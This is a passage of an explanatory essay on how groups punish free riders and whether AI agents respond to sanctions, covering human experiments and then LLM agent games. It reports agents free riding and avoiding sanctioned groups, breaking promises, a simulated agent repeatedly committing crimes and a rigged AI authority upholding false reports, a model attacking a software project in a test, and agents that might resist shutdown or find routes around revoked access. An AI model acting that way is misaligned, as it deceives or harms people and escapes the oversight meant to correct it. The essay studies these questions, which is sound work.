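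Later rounds have no signalling. People who have been punished cooperate to avoid more punishment, though they still defect one time in ten. Punishers keep punishing as long as enough others punished last time.

Suppose, for example, that a member who cooperates gives up 1 unit and produces 4 units, which all 18 members share. Each member then gains 3 units per round if everyone cooperates. A member who sends the signal loses 1.5 units. A member who is punished also loses 1.5 units, which is more than anyone saves by defecting. The loss from punishing falls quickly as more people join in, because a heavily outnumbered target can do little harm in return.

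| Punishers | Cost to each of punishing one defector | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| 9 | 0.02 | 0.17 |

Suppose a punisher acts only if at least three others have signalled, so that punishment takes four people. If only three signal, each sees just two other signals, doesn't punish, and loses the 1.5 units spent on signalling. If four signal, each spends about 1.3 units punishing the 14 defectors. Ignoring the occasional defections, each punisher ends the first round 2.9 units down, then gains 3 units from one round of full cooperation.

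Someone who punished all 17 others alone would spend 25.5 units in the first round. She would then spend about 2.6 units per round, nearly all of her gain from cooperation, on punishing occasional defectors.

The threshold also reduces second-order free riding. When a group has exactly four punishers, none of them can leave the work to the others, because punishment would stop and so would cooperation, but a fifth punisher could drop out without losing anything. The population therefore settles over time into a mixture of punishers and non-punishers. With a threshold of four, groups achieve about two thirds of the gains that higher thresholds make possible.

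Punishment is harder to establish when punishers are rare, because most of them are alone in their group and spend resources on a signal that no one else responds to. In the model with these payoffs, rare punishers can still spread if the threshold is four or lower and group members are slightly related, as they are in human foraging groups.

The model makes two assumptions that might not hold for a strong target. One is that punishers are safer in larger groups. A larger group might have little advantage over a company that can sue a hundred critics almost as easily as one, or over an AI agent that can run many copies of itself. If joining forces did not reduce the total burden of punishing, punishers would have to be much more common before natural selection favoured them.

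The other assumption is that only cooperators can punish together. McCabe (2014), in *Coordinated Punishment Does Not Proliferate When Defectors Can Also Punish Cooperators*, let defectors do so too. Coordinated punishers could still take over a population of defectors who did not punish, but not one of defectors who jointly punished cooperators. Coordination therefore helps whichever side achieves it, and AI agents that share information quickly might coordinate better than the people trying to restrain them.

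### Do people punish when others do?

In *People prefer coordinated punishment in cooperative interactions*, Molleman, Kölle and colleagues (2019) tested whether people want to punish together, using an online experiment with 4,320 Americans. In groups of three, each person chose once between cooperating, which gave everyone in the group 2 units, and defecting, which gave only the defector 5. The computer then made two members punishers and the third their target. Each punisher could pay 1 unit to take 3 from the target, and decided in advance whether to do so if the other punisher punished and whether to do so if the other did not.

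In the first of two studies, 79 per cent of participants never punished. Overall, 15.5 per cent punished if the other punisher did, and 11.1 per cent punished if the other punisher did not. Of the 584 people across both studies who punished in at least one case, 43 per cent punished only if the other did, 32 per cent punished regardless, and 25 per cent punished only if the other did not.

These people had no practical reason to want others to punish with them, because the target could not retaliate and one punishment did the same damage whether or not a second followed. People would have more reason to want others to join them against a dangerous target, so the experiment may understate how much they care about punishing together. But only about one in ten of all the punishers in the first study had this preference, and by far the most common response was to do nothing.

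Joint punishment also needs someone to start it. People who punished whether or not others did reported more anger than those who punished only when others did too (3.8 against 3.1 on a seven-point scale). It may therefore take a few angry people to start a punishment that calmer people then join.

In *Conditional punishment* (Li, Molleman and van Dolder, 2020), 999 people decided how severely to punish a partner who defected. They could make the punishment depend on how people in an earlier group had behaved, although that group had no effect on their earnings. Some punished more when cooperation had been common in the earlier group, and others when punishment had been common. The latter assigned 0.8 punishment points on average if the earlier group had assigned none, and 6.5 if it had assigned the maximum of 10.

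Li and colleagues then modelled a large population in which people cooperate if they expect more than half of the others to punish defectors. Conditional punishers join in once they believe that more than half of the population cooperates, or that more than half punishes. Cooperation prevails in the long run if:

share who always punish + ½ × share who punish conditionally > ½

If 30 per cent of the population always punishes, more than 40 per cent must be willing to follow them. If nobody follows, more than half must always punish. These thresholds come from a simplified case in which mistakes are very rare, so they are a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

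Even when people punish together, they may not end up better off. Calabuig, Jiménez-Jiménez and Olcina (2024), in *Coordinated and uncoordinated punishment in a team investment game*, gave one player control over how much to return to two investors. When the investors could coordinate their punishment, they invested more and got more back. But they also punished more often, which destroyed the extra gains. The results suggest that the three players would have earned most with no punishment.

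### Foragers and would-be chiefs

The best-known field evidence of weak people restraining a strong one comes from the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, whom Boyd and colleagues cite. In a survey published in 1993, and later in the book *Hierarchy in the Forest*, Boehm argued that some foragers do want power, and that they remain equal because the others stop anyone who tries to take it. When a skilled hunter boasts or starts giving orders, people mock him, ignore him or move away. If he persists, they may expel him, and some groups have agreed to kill a man who terrorised them. Boehm called this a reverse dominance hierarchy, because the weaker members jointly dominate the strongest.

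Disapproval is among the mildest of these sanctions, and a bully can ignore it when it comes from one person. *Cultural evolution in the laboratory* argues that such mild punishment works only when many people use it consistently.

Boehm's critics dispute how much punishment this involves. Guala, who found little costly punishment in small societies, accepts that people there sanction others collectively, but argues that acting together puts little burden on the punishers. Bowles, Boyd and colleagues, in *The punishment that sustains cooperation is often coordinated and costly*, reply that punishers often bear some burden even when they act together. David Erdal and Andrew Whiten argue that much of the behaviour looks more like individuals refusing to take orders than a group ruling its leaders.

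A list of egalitarian societies is also a selected sample, because it leaves out any society in which the bully won. Some foragers of the Pacific Northwest coast, who could store large catches of salmon, had hereditary nobles and slaves, so the weaker members do not always win.

The physical balance of power among foragers unusually favours coalitions. James Woodburn, who studied the Hadza of Tanzania, pointed out that any man there had the weapons to ambush another or kill him in his sleep. The strongest forager is not much stronger than the next, and he has to sleep. An AI agent with copies on many computers would not be vulnerable in this way, so Boehm's evidence is more relevant to the managers of an AI company than to the agent.

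### Moving to a group with sanctions

People can also act together by leaving free riders behind. Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach (2006) let 84 people choose each round between a group with sanctions and a group without. Their summary, quoted in Giberson's *Punish or Perish?* (2006), describes an "initial aversion" to the group with sanctions, followed by a steady migration into it.

Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues (2023), in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European countries. Twelve people at a time played 30 rounds. Each round, they chose a group and decided how many of their 20 tokens to contribute. The experimenter multiplied each group's contributions by 1.6 and divided them equally among its members. Everyone then received another 20 tokens, which members of the group with sanctions could spend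 to punish or reward one another. Each token spent on punishment removed three tokens from the recipient, and each token spent on reward added one. Someone who did nothing in a round earned about 40 tokens, while each member of a group that cooperated fully without punishment earned 52.

| Final round | Share choosing sanctions | Contribution with sanctions | Contribution without | Earnings with sanctions | Earnings without |
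|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original study | 93% | 19.3 | 3.2 | 51.4 | 41.9 |
| Zurich | 97% | 19.8 | 2.0 | 50.1 | 41.2 |
| Utrecht | 92% | 18.2 | 2.1 | 49.1 | 41.3 |
| Valencia | 92% | 10.7 | 1.3 | 45.3 | 40.8 |
| Nuremberg | 88% | 18.9 | 3.4 | 50.6 | 42.0 |
| Warsaw | 83% | 18.0 | 2.4 | 45.8 | 41.4 |
| Bologna | 81% | 16.1 | 3.0 | 48.0 | 41.8 |
| Oxford | 64% | 14.4 | 2.2 | 42.6 | 41.3 |

The original result replicated fully in five of the seven laboratories. In the other two, Warsaw and Oxford, people with sanctions contributed far more than people without them but did not earn significantly more.

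Free riders could escape these peer sanctions by staying in the other group, but almost nobody was left there to exploit. Partners can therefore weaken a strong actor by leaving, without having to fight it, provided the actor needs partners and cannot follow them.

### Handing power to one member

A group that stays together can instead use central punishment, in which one authority or designated member punishes on behalf of everyone. *Punitive preferences, monetary incentives and tacit coordination in the punishment of defectors* (Diekmann and Przepiorka, 2015) suggests that this could have begun with groups leaving punishment to their strongest member.

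*Building the Leviathan* (Gross, Méder and colleagues, 2016) tested whether people would themselves give one member more punishing power than the others. In Maastricht, 350 students played 20 rounds in fixed groups of five. Each contributed token returned 0.3 tokens to every member. Each member began with a punishing power of one, which let her remove one token from another member for each token she spent. In some groups, members could give any part of their power to others before each round and change that choice in the next. A member who received all the power of three others could remove four tokens for each token she spent.

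A lone free rider in this game gains 14 tokens by contributing nothing. Each member can assign her at most 10 punishment points, so a member with a power of one can remove only 10 tokens, too few to deter her. A member with a power of four can deter her with four points, which remove 16 tokens.

The transfer does not increase the maximum damage the group can do. Four members who each have a power of one can remove 40 tokens by spending 40 in total, while one member with a power of four can remove 40 by spending 10. The transfer reduces the tokens spent on punishment and removes the need to wait for others, but a target who could survive punishment by the whole group could also survive this.

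Cooperation fell steadily in groups that could not transfer power, but rose slightly in those that could. A third set of groups shows that choosing the punisher mattered. In these groups, the computer gave each member the same power in each round as a member of a group that could transfer power. Cooperation declined, and the decline was not significantly different from that in groups with fixed power.

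Members who gave away their power to punish tended to punish little themselves. They gave it mostly to people who contributed and had punished free riders. These powerful members then punished more and earned less than the rest of their group, so they were not doing it for the money. Delegating in effect let second-order free riders, who leave punishment to others, help with it, and the other members did not punish them for delegating.

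Cooperation increased in 17 of the 27 groups that could transfer power and fell in the other 10. Both kinds of group started with similar contributions and transferred similar amounts of power for most of the game. In the groups where cooperation fell, members passed power around in circles or gave it to people who did not reliably punish free riders.

### Voting for an authority

Larger groups usually settle such matters by vote. *Firing the right bullets* (Liu, Riyanto and Zhang, 2019) summarises a series of experiments on this kind of voting. In one, Putterman, Tyran and Kamei (2011) let groups vote on the rules for formal sanctions, which a central authority imposes under rules set in advance. Most people learned to choose rules that solved the free-rider problem. In two others, Markussen, Putterman and Tyran (2014) and Kamei, Putterman and Tyran (2015) let groups choose between formal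 sanctions and peer punishment. People preferred peer punishment when formal sanctions were expensive to run.

That preference can make sense, because an authority costs money even when everyone obeys, while peers pay only when they punish. In Nikiforakis and Normann's experiment, groups with a punishing power of four already earned 28.1 of a possible 32 tokens per player per round, so even a perfect authority would be worth at most 3.9 tokens to them. Groups with weaker punishment have more to gain from an authority. Those with a power of one earned 22.3 tokens, so it would be worth up to 9.7 to them.

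Groups that punish through a single authority still have to get everyone to pay for it. Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski (2012), in *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment*, found that most participants chose to fund a central punisher when it also punished cooperators who did not help fund it. Its supporters then kept one another paying, even when there were no free riders to punish.

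Voting may also make a sanction more effective. Liu and colleagues describe experiments by Tyran and Feld (2006), in which mild sanctions did little when the experimenters imposed them but substantially raised cooperation when participants chose them. Members learn from a vote how many others want the rule, which may give conditional cooperators the reassurance they need to cooperate.

In the laboratory, however, the computer deducted the fine, so the winning side could always carry out its decision. People could vote to penalise an AI agent and still be unable to enforce the penalty.

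### Punishing only the lowest contributor

An authority with limited resources may not be able to punish everyone who breaks a rule. Andreoni and Gee (2012) proposed punishing only the lowest contributor, a mechanism they called the hired gun. Liu and colleagues compare it to police who ticket only the fastest car on the road. If every driver tries to avoid being the fastest, they all slow down.

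The rule sets the fine as follows:

fine for the lowest contributor = second-lowest contribution − lowest contribution + 1

If several players tie for lowest, each pays this fine. If the whole group ties below full contribution, everyone pays one token. If everyone contributes everything, nobody pays.

In the running example, suppose four players contribute 20, 20, 10 and 4. The last player pays a fine of 10 − 4 + 1 = 7 tokens. If she had contributed 11, she would have given up another 7 × 0.6 = 4.2 tokens but avoided the fine, so she does better to overtake the player above her. That player is now the lowest, faces a fine of 2, and has a similar reason to contribute more. The increases stop only when everyone contributes 20. At that point, a player who cut her contribution to 19 would save 0.6 tokens but pay a fine of 2.

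Andreoni and Gee found that the rule worked well with six possible levels of contribution. Liu and colleagues allowed 21 levels and varied the size of the fines. The rule still worked with smaller fines, as long as the lowest contributor lost more than the gap between her and the next player. When the fine only equalled the gap, contributions declined over time, although in theory they should have reached the maximum.

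The rule could suit a regulator that can punish only one AI company at a time. But the regulator must be able to impose a fine larger than that company's gain, and the companies must be competing to avoid last place. If one company is too strong to fine, it could stay in last place permanently, and the others would have no reason to improve. Companies that agreed to keep the same low standard would face only the small fine for a tie.

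### A punisher who breaks the rules

Computers applied the hired-gun rule in these experiments. Outside the laboratory, a person or an organisation has to apply it, and may use the power for other purposes. Hoeft and Mill studied this with 384 participants in Bonn, who played 30 rounds in groups of four. The computer randomly chose one member of each group as the only punisher for the whole game. All four members could contribute up to 20 tokens, at a return of 0.5.

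Punishing cost the punisher nothing, and each punishment token removed one token from its target. Some punishers had 30 punishment tokens per round, just enough to cancel the gains of three free riders. Others had 120, enough to take everything the other three members earned. In half of the groups, everyone saw what each member had contributed. In the rest, only the punisher saw this, and the others saw just the total. Nobody could punish the punisher.

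Hoeft and Mill counted it as abuse when a punisher penalised someone who had contributed more than the punisher had. They measured the abuse by the difference in contributions, so a punisher who gave 5 tokens and penalised someone who gave 18 had an abuse score of 13.

| Punishment tokens | Individual contributions visible to all | Punishers who abused their power at least once | Who did so in more than 10 rounds | Average abuse, in tokens |
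|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | no | 88% | 71% | 7.2 |
| 30 | yes | 83% | 54% | 5.8 |
| 120 | no | 83% | 79% | 8.5 |
| 120 | yes | 79% | 42% | 4.0 |

Overall, 83 per cent of punishers did this at least once. A single instance is weak evidence of abuse, because a punisher trying to raise the group's standards might ask for slightly more than he had just contributed. Doing it in more than 10 rounds is harder to excuse, and most punishers did so in every version except the one with great power and visible contributions.

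When contributions were hidden, abuse grew faster among punishers with more power. Making contributions visible roughly halved the average abuse by the most powerful punishers, but did not significantly change the average abuse by those with less power. The others could not retaliate in either case, so shame or concern for appearances probably held the powerful back. Hoeft and Mill did not try to separate these motives.

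### Keeping the punisher answerable

The powerful members in Maastricht made sacrifices for their groups, while most of those in Bonn exempted themselves from the rules they enforced. Several differences between the experiments could explain this. The Maastricht students chose their punishers, saw whom the punishers targeted and could take the power back after any round. Their punishers also had to pay to punish. In Bonn the computer chose the punishers, who punished for free and kept their position whatever they did.

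Letting a group choose its punisher is probably not enough to stop the punisher from free-riding. Hoeft and Mill cite experiments by Castillo and Hamman in which elected punishers also contributed less than their share. The option to remove a bad punisher may matter more, although neither experiment tested it separately.

Making punishers answerable carries a risk, because people who fear revenge punish less. Kamei and Putterman's *In Broad Daylight* found that cooperation and earnings suffered when players learned only who had punished them and could punish only those people in return. Both rose in a version where everyone saw who had punished whom, could look up past behaviour and could punish anyone in the group. In versions with full information, players retaliated less against people who had punished low contributors than against people who had punished high contributors. Punishers seem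 to be safer answering to the whole group than only to their targets.

A coalition against a powerful AI company would need enough combined power to outweigh what the company gains, and its members would have to expect one another to join. If it has only just enough members, the company can defeat it by buying off or frightening one of them. In the example that opened this section, any one of the three contributors would save more than 16 tokens by staying out, so a small bribe might be enough. Spare members make the coalition harder to break, and a permanent authority removes the need to assemble one each time. But an authority strong enough to close an AI company could also misuse that power, so the people who grant the power need to see how the authority uses it and be able to take it back.

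## Do AI agents respond to being punished?

The people who lost tokens in these experiments wanted the money the tokens stood for. Since 2025, researchers have run similar games with language models, and most of the models have not reacted to punishment as people do.

Punishment can affect a language model in fewer ways than it can affect a person. The model produces each move by continuing a text that normally contains the rules, its instructions and a record of earlier rounds. Its parameters do not change during the game, so losing a game token can affect its next move only if the record shows the loss and the model's training or instructions lead it to treat a loss as a reason to act differently.

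### The same game with different players

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, ran the game played in the 16 cities with Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models. Groups of four copies played ten rounds with the usual 20 tokens, a return of 0.4 and a punishing power of three. Teo told them that punishment was anonymous. In the human experiments that Teo uses for comparison, the option to punish raised final-round contributions from 3.0 to 15.2 tokens.

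| Model size, in billions of parameters | Final contribution without punishment | Final contribution with punishment | Change | Extra punishment received per extra token contributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.78 | 9.53 | −0.25 | 0.07 |
| 1.5 | 12.99 | 10.79 | −2.20 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 11.45 | 9.12 | −2.32 | −0.01 |
| 7 | 15.56 | 13.59 | −1.97 | 0.54 |
| 14 | 12.47 | 10.29 | −2.18 | 0.41 |
| 32 | 8.01 | 7.50 | −0.51 | −0.25 |

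Contributions fell at every size, but the models may still have responded to punishment. Three of the six models punished high contributors more than low ones (last column), so a player in those groups who wanted to avoid punishment would have contributed less.

The other model sizes are harder to explain this way. The largest fall in contributions came at 3 billion parameters, where contributing more did not change how much a player was punished. The 32-billion-parameter model punished low contributors, as people usually do, but contributions still did not rise. If Teo counted punishment in points, each of which removes three tokens, contributing an extra token with the 32-billion-parameter model saved a player 0.75 tokens of punishment, slightly more than the 0.6 tokens it cost.

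The models hardly retaliated. The correlation between the punishment a player received in one round and the punishment it handed out in the next stayed between −0.13 and 0.12. The models with 1.5 and 14 billion parameters already punished high contributors in the first round, before anyone had punished them.

Teo also tested four different names for the same penalty. The 14-billion-parameter model's contributions ended at 5.9 tokens when the instructions used the word "points" and 10.7 when they used "punishment", a bigger difference than adding the penalty had made. But contributions ended higher than they did without punishment in only one of the 16 combinations of model and wording that Teo reports. These figures may understate how much the models punished, because Teo's program counted unreadable replies as no punishment.

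Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested a wider range of small models, including versions of Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi. Punishment significantly lowered final contributions in four of the nine models that allowed a comparison, in one case by 53 per cent of what players had. Contributions fell furthest in the models that spent most on punishment (a rank correlation of −0.84). The 8- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 3 never punished anyone, and their contributions did not change. Falling contributions may also have provoked punishment, so the correlation does not establish which came first.

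Some of these models had little free riding to correct. Without punishment, people's contributions usually decline over ten rounds, but only one of Bin Tareaf's models showed that decline. Four of the 11 models with enough data were still contributing at least 97 per cent of their tokens in the last round. Punishment could hardly have raised their contributions, but that does not explain why it lowered contributions elsewhere.

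All of these models are small enough to run on a single graphics card or a researcher's own machine, and Bin Tareaf warns that the results do not show how frontier models behave.

### Models that stay away from sanctions

Larger models might understand the threat of punishment better, but that understanding can also help them avoid being punished. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment in which players choose each round between a group with sanctions and a group without. Seven copies of one model played 15 rounds, with a record of the previous five. The rules for punishments and rewards were the same as for people.

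The first four models in the table are ordinary language models. The rest are reasoning models, trained to work through a problem step by step before answering. A free rider here is a player who contributed five tokens or fewer.

| Model | Average contribution, out of 20 | Chose the group with sanctions | Free riders | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% | 0.06 |
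| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70.5% | 29.5% | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 42.9% | 7.2% | 0.22 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 51.4% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 69.3% | 0.60 |

OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini became free riders, and o1-mini mostly stayed in the group without sanctions. In one explanation, it wrote that nobody there could enforce cooperation, so contributing nothing would earn it the most. People in the original experiment steadily moved to the group with sanctions. At low and medium reasoning effort, o3-mini rarely free rode and contributed a moderate amount throughout, so reasoning does not always lead to free riding. The o1-preview and high-effort o3-mini results come from a single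 run each, while the others are averages of five runs.

Every model gave more rewards than punishments, whereas people in the original experiment punished 1.66 times for every reward. Llama-3.3-70B contributed about as much as people did but almost never punished, so its cooperation did not depend on anyone carrying out the threat of punishment.

Groups of agents also seem reluctant to make peer punishment a rule. In *Internal vs. External*, Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026) let groups of six agents write their own laws. All the agents ran on GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. Every ten turns, each agent could propose up to two changes, and the group adopted those that won a majority. In 30 runs across three games, no agent proposed that members punish one another at their own expense.

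Only ten of those runs were public goods games, where the rules offered punishment as a move. Of the 30 groups, 29 adopted some kind of administrative penalty, such as a 5 per cent deduction for contributing too little, so the agents did not object to penalties as such. But the simulation had no official to carry out these penalties, and the groups did not create one.

Niranjani and colleagues also used a search program to find good rules for the agents. For the public goods game, the two main rules were to contribute all ten tokens every round and to spend one token punishing anyone who gave less. Groups that received these rules did better than groups that wrote their own, and they spent almost nothing on punishment. This could mean that the threat of punishment deterred agents from giving less, or that they were just following the first rule.

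### A manager who can punish

Some of the best evidence that language models respond to sanctions comes from games in which one player can punish the others. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in groups of five over 20 rounds. One player acted as manager and could spend up to ten tokens a round on punishment and another ten on rewards. Each token spent on punishment took three from the punished player.

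With no manager and no communication, xAI's Grok 3 contributed something in 16 per cent of cases and Alibaba's Qwen Plus never did. With a manager, Grok contributed in every case and Qwen in 56 to 76 per cent, depending on how the group got its manager. But the games with a manager also let players send messages. In groups with messages and no manager, Grok contributed in 95 per cent of cases and Qwen in 62 per cent. The manager therefore seems to have added little for Grok, and for Qwen the effect seems to have been between a fall of 6 percentage points and a rise of 14.

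Groups that mixed models give a fairer comparison because their members could send messages whether or not they had a manager. Each mixture contained five of the six models: Grok 3, Qwen Plus, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3. With an elected manager, players contributed in 99 to 100 per cent of cases. Without one, the rate was 9 to 19.5 percentage points lower in all five mixtures that included Qwen, and half a point lower in the one that did not. In unmanaged mixtures containing both Qwen and Grok, those two models had drifted towards contributing nothing by the last round.

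An authority therefore seems to help when a group contains several likely free riders, although this manager could reward as well as punish. The size of the effect is uncertain because Seyedin and colleagues ran each version about five times and do not report how much the results varied between runs. The variation must have been large, because Gemini contributed in 96 per cent of cases in one experiment without a manager or messages, and in 55.5 per cent in another with the same rules.

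A group with only one likely free rider may not need an authority. In another game without a manager, one Qwen Plus player joined four copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and players contributed 99.5 per cent of the time over 20 rounds. However, they could send messages, and messages alone had already raised Qwen's cooperation.

With the manager in place, Qwen's players still promised more than they contributed in 13 to 33 per cent of the messages that contained a promise.

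Each player in these games had instructions to maximise its own total earnings, which gave it a reason to avoid fines. Teo's neutral instructions described the payoffs but set no goal, which may partly explain why punishment had so little effect there.

### An offender that carried on

*Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, November 2026) reports a more open-ended test in a simulated town. The town was modelled on Emergence World, an earlier simulation in which a society of Grok agents had collapsed into violence. Its ten agents all ran on a version of Grok 4.20, but each had its own written profile. They could talk, work, vote and make proposals, but also punch, intimidate or rob each other, or burn down buildings. Each agent took one turn per game hour. Committing crimes raised an agent's "Influence", which raised its pay.

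In the third of the paper's four studies, any victim or witness could report a crime from anywhere, and the offender lost Influence as soon as a report was proven. In one version, reports depended on witnesses and were proven only as often as police in New South Wales clear up similar crimes. In the other, a signed record of every action proved every genuine report. Each version ran five times, and each run lasted two game days.

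| | Proof from witnesses | Proof from the record |
|---|---|---|
| Crimes | 154 | 118 |
| Reports | 50 | 39 |
| Proven reports, each leading to a sanction | 21 | 36 |
| Sanctions after which the same agent offended again | 18 | 31 |
| Crimes by everyone except the main offender | 28 | 11 |

An agent called Anchor committed 233 of the 272 crimes and kept offending despite receiving 54 of the 57 sanctions. Punished agents typically offended again on their next turn, after a median gap of one game hour. After eight of the sanctions, the punished agent did not offend again, but seven of those eight came in the last two hours of a run.

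Anchor had instructions in its profile to create productive conflict, including through physical confrontation. In its written reasoning, it treated being reported as more conflict, not as a loss. Hyland-Wood and colleagues conclude that an agent like this acts from its instructions, so a penalty may not change its behaviour if the instructions stay the same.

There is a simpler explanation, which the paper's own figures support. An act of intimidation gained the offender 80 points of Influence, and a sanction for it cost 210. The average penalty for each crime was therefore:

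expected penalty = share of crimes reported × share of reports proven × 210

Agents reported about a third of crimes. The expected penalty was about 69 points with proof from the record and 34 with proof from witnesses, both less than the 80 points gained from intimidation. An agent that cared only about Influence would therefore also have kept offending. For intimidation to lose points on average, the other agents would have had to report more than 38 per cent of cases with proof from the record, or 78 per cent with proof from witnesses. The experiment therefore cannot show whether Anchor would have ignored a penalty that outweighed the gain. Anchor's reasoning suggests that it would have, since it did not count a report as a loss.

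The other nine agents may have been more responsive. They ran on the same model and faced the same penalties, but committed 11 crimes when proof was certain and 28 when it was not. Their instructions also stated that a reported crime would always be proven, and that statement may have deterred them as much as the sanctions did. Results varied widely between runs, and with so few runs, the researchers did no significance tests. Hyland-Wood and colleagues also cite *Law in Silico*, a 2025 study in which agents that expected harsher punishment committed fewer simulated crimes in single decisions. This is consistent with some agents responding to written threats, even if actual sanctions have little effect on an agent like Anchor.

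Offenders in the town committed 32 crimes against agents who had reported them. Hyland-Wood and colleagues describe these crimes as retribution, but the count alone does not establish revenge. The 32 crimes are 12 per cent of the total, and an offender choosing victims at random would direct 11 per cent of its crimes at each of its nine neighbours.

Blocking crimes worked much better than punishing them. When software refused the four criminal actions before they took effect, agents committed no crimes in eight runs, despite 124 attempts. The refusal had to cover every harmful action. When the software allowed a limited number of each crime in one run, the agents used up their allowance of intimidation and moved on to punching. The researchers have an interest in this result because they helped design the software that kept the record and refused the actions. However, they registered their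 plans before the main runs and published the data.

Their fourth study shows how a dishonest authority can misuse punishment. The researchers divided the agents among three organisations and let one of them run the town dishonestly. That organisation upheld all 55 of its own false reports against innocent agents and none of the 42 complaints that agents filed about crimes by its own side. Agents from the other two organisations kept reporting, with 3 complaints on the first day and 24 on the second, although none succeeded. They never proposed expelling an agent of the organisation that was cheating them.

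### What would an agent mind losing?

The legal scholar Noam Kolt argues in *Governing AI Agents* (2025) that familiar sanctions depend on human motives. A fine deters someone who wants money, and shame deters someone who cares what others think. An AI agent may lack both motives. It can correctly predict the fine for an act and still have no reason to avoid being fined.

Another of Bin Tareaf's experiments tested something close to this. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split 100 points and the other accepts or rejects the offer. Normally both get nothing if the second player rejects the offer, but Bin Tareaf changed the rule so that rejecting it gave the second player 40 points. A second player who wanted as many points as possible would then reject every offer below 40.

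Only one of the 12 models did so reliably, a small reasoning model derived from DeepSeek's R1. Two others moved part of the way towards the right threshold, and two moved in the wrong direction. The 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3 accepted every offer, including 10 points when it could have had 40. Taking points away from such a model, or threatening to, is unlikely to change its behaviour, even if the failure may reflect poor reasoning about an unfamiliar rule rather than indifference to points.

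There is slight evidence that AI agents respond to being punished publicly. Seyedin and colleagues compared punishment that everyone could see, along with the manager's reasons, with punishment whose source was hidden even from the target. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and Grok 3 never broke a promise about what they would contribute when punishment was public, but did break promises in 2.0, 2.4 and 4.3 per cent of cases, respectively, when it was anonymous. Qwen Plus broke about 21 per cent of its promises under both rules. The differences are small, and players also learn more clearly what the manager expects when punishment is public, so shame may not explain them.

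A developer could try to supply the missing motives by training an agent to value money, reputation or its own continued operation. Kolt objects that this would create new risks. The agent would have a reason to accumulate money if it minded losing it, to conceal its mistakes if it cared about its reputation, and to resist being switched off if it wanted to keep running. The motives that make people punishable also lead them to hide offences and take revenge on their accusers, and a capable agent might do both more effectively.

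### Retraining and retirement

A developer who can retrain a model or replace it with a better-behaved one does not need it to respond to fines. Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite two results that suggest how much retraining or replacement can achieve. In the first, extra training on documents describing how an openly available model should behave cut a measure of its harmful conduct from 54 to 7 per cent. In the second, Anthropic replayed a July 2026 test in which a Claude model had attacked a real software project. The original model began the attack in 83 per cent of runs, and newer Claude models did so in 0 to 13 per cent. Some of that improvement may not carry over to ordinary use, because the newer models also said more often that they were being tested. The UK AI Security Institute, which ran the original test, reports this in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026).

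Agents also do respond to a penalty when it is part of their training. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) describes pricing algorithms that learned by trial and error to maximise profit in a simulated market. The algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level and, when a rival undercut them, to punish it with a temporary price war. Lost profit changed their behaviour because they were trained to maximise profit. They were not language models, and the rule they enforced against one another harmed customers.

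Unlike peer punishment, retraining requires access to the model's parameters. A customer cheated by an agent can complain to the operator but cannot retrain the agent. An operator that rents the model from a developer may not be able to retrain it either. Once a developer has released a model for anyone to download, retiring it does not affect the copies other people are running.

### Who supplied the stakes?

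All the games with language models share a weakness, which is that the experimenter usually had to tell the players that what they could lose mattered. Anagnou and Salge call this "loading stakes into the agents" and argue that such experiments cannot show what the agents would care about without being told.

The instructions varied widely between studies. Seyedin and colleagues told their players to maximise earnings. Niranjani and colleagues told theirs that they had to accumulate wealth to survive, because the simulation eliminated the poorest player every ten rounds. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues deliberately set no goal, and Anchor's profile called for conflict. In Bin Tareaf's repeated prisoner's dilemma, adding a sentence that described the player as self-interested changed Google's Gemma 2 from cooperating in every round to never cooperating.

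The instructions given to agents weaken the evidence both for and against deterrence. An agent told to maximise earnings may avoid fines only because it is following instructions. If nobody has given an agent a reason to want tokens, the fact that it ignores fines does not show that it cannot be deterred.

Anagnou and Salge propose looking at behaviour first. They define an agent as having a stake in something if it changes what it does when that thing is threatened. To test whether sanctions maintain a rule in a group of agents, a researcher can remove the agents' power to reward or punish one another and see whether the rule survives. If it does, the researcher still has to check whether sanctions established it earlier. Anagnou and Salge ask where the stake came from only after these tests, including whether the model learned it from human behaviour during training.

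The objection matters less for agents at work than for claims about what language models want. A working agent also gets its goals largely from instructions, and most instructions give it a task to finish. Losing access to a tool or an account would make the task harder, so people can threaten to take that access away. But the agent would also have a reason to find another route to the same tool, and Anchor's record suggests that it will keep looking for as long as its instructions tell it to.

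## Two models of an AI too strong to sanction

The researchers who ran these games could stop the agents at any time. Nobody can safely experiment on an AI that people cannot stop, so what we know about that case comes from theory. In one 2026 model, self-interest keeps even an extremely strong AI from taking everything people have. In another 2026 model, the AI's self-interest protects people only while they can withhold something it needs or seriously damage it.

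Both models allow for a misaligned AI, meaning one whose goals differ from the ones people want it to have. They assume that the AI pursues its goals rationally and responds to gains and losses, which many current AI systems do not reliably do.

### Buying or stealing

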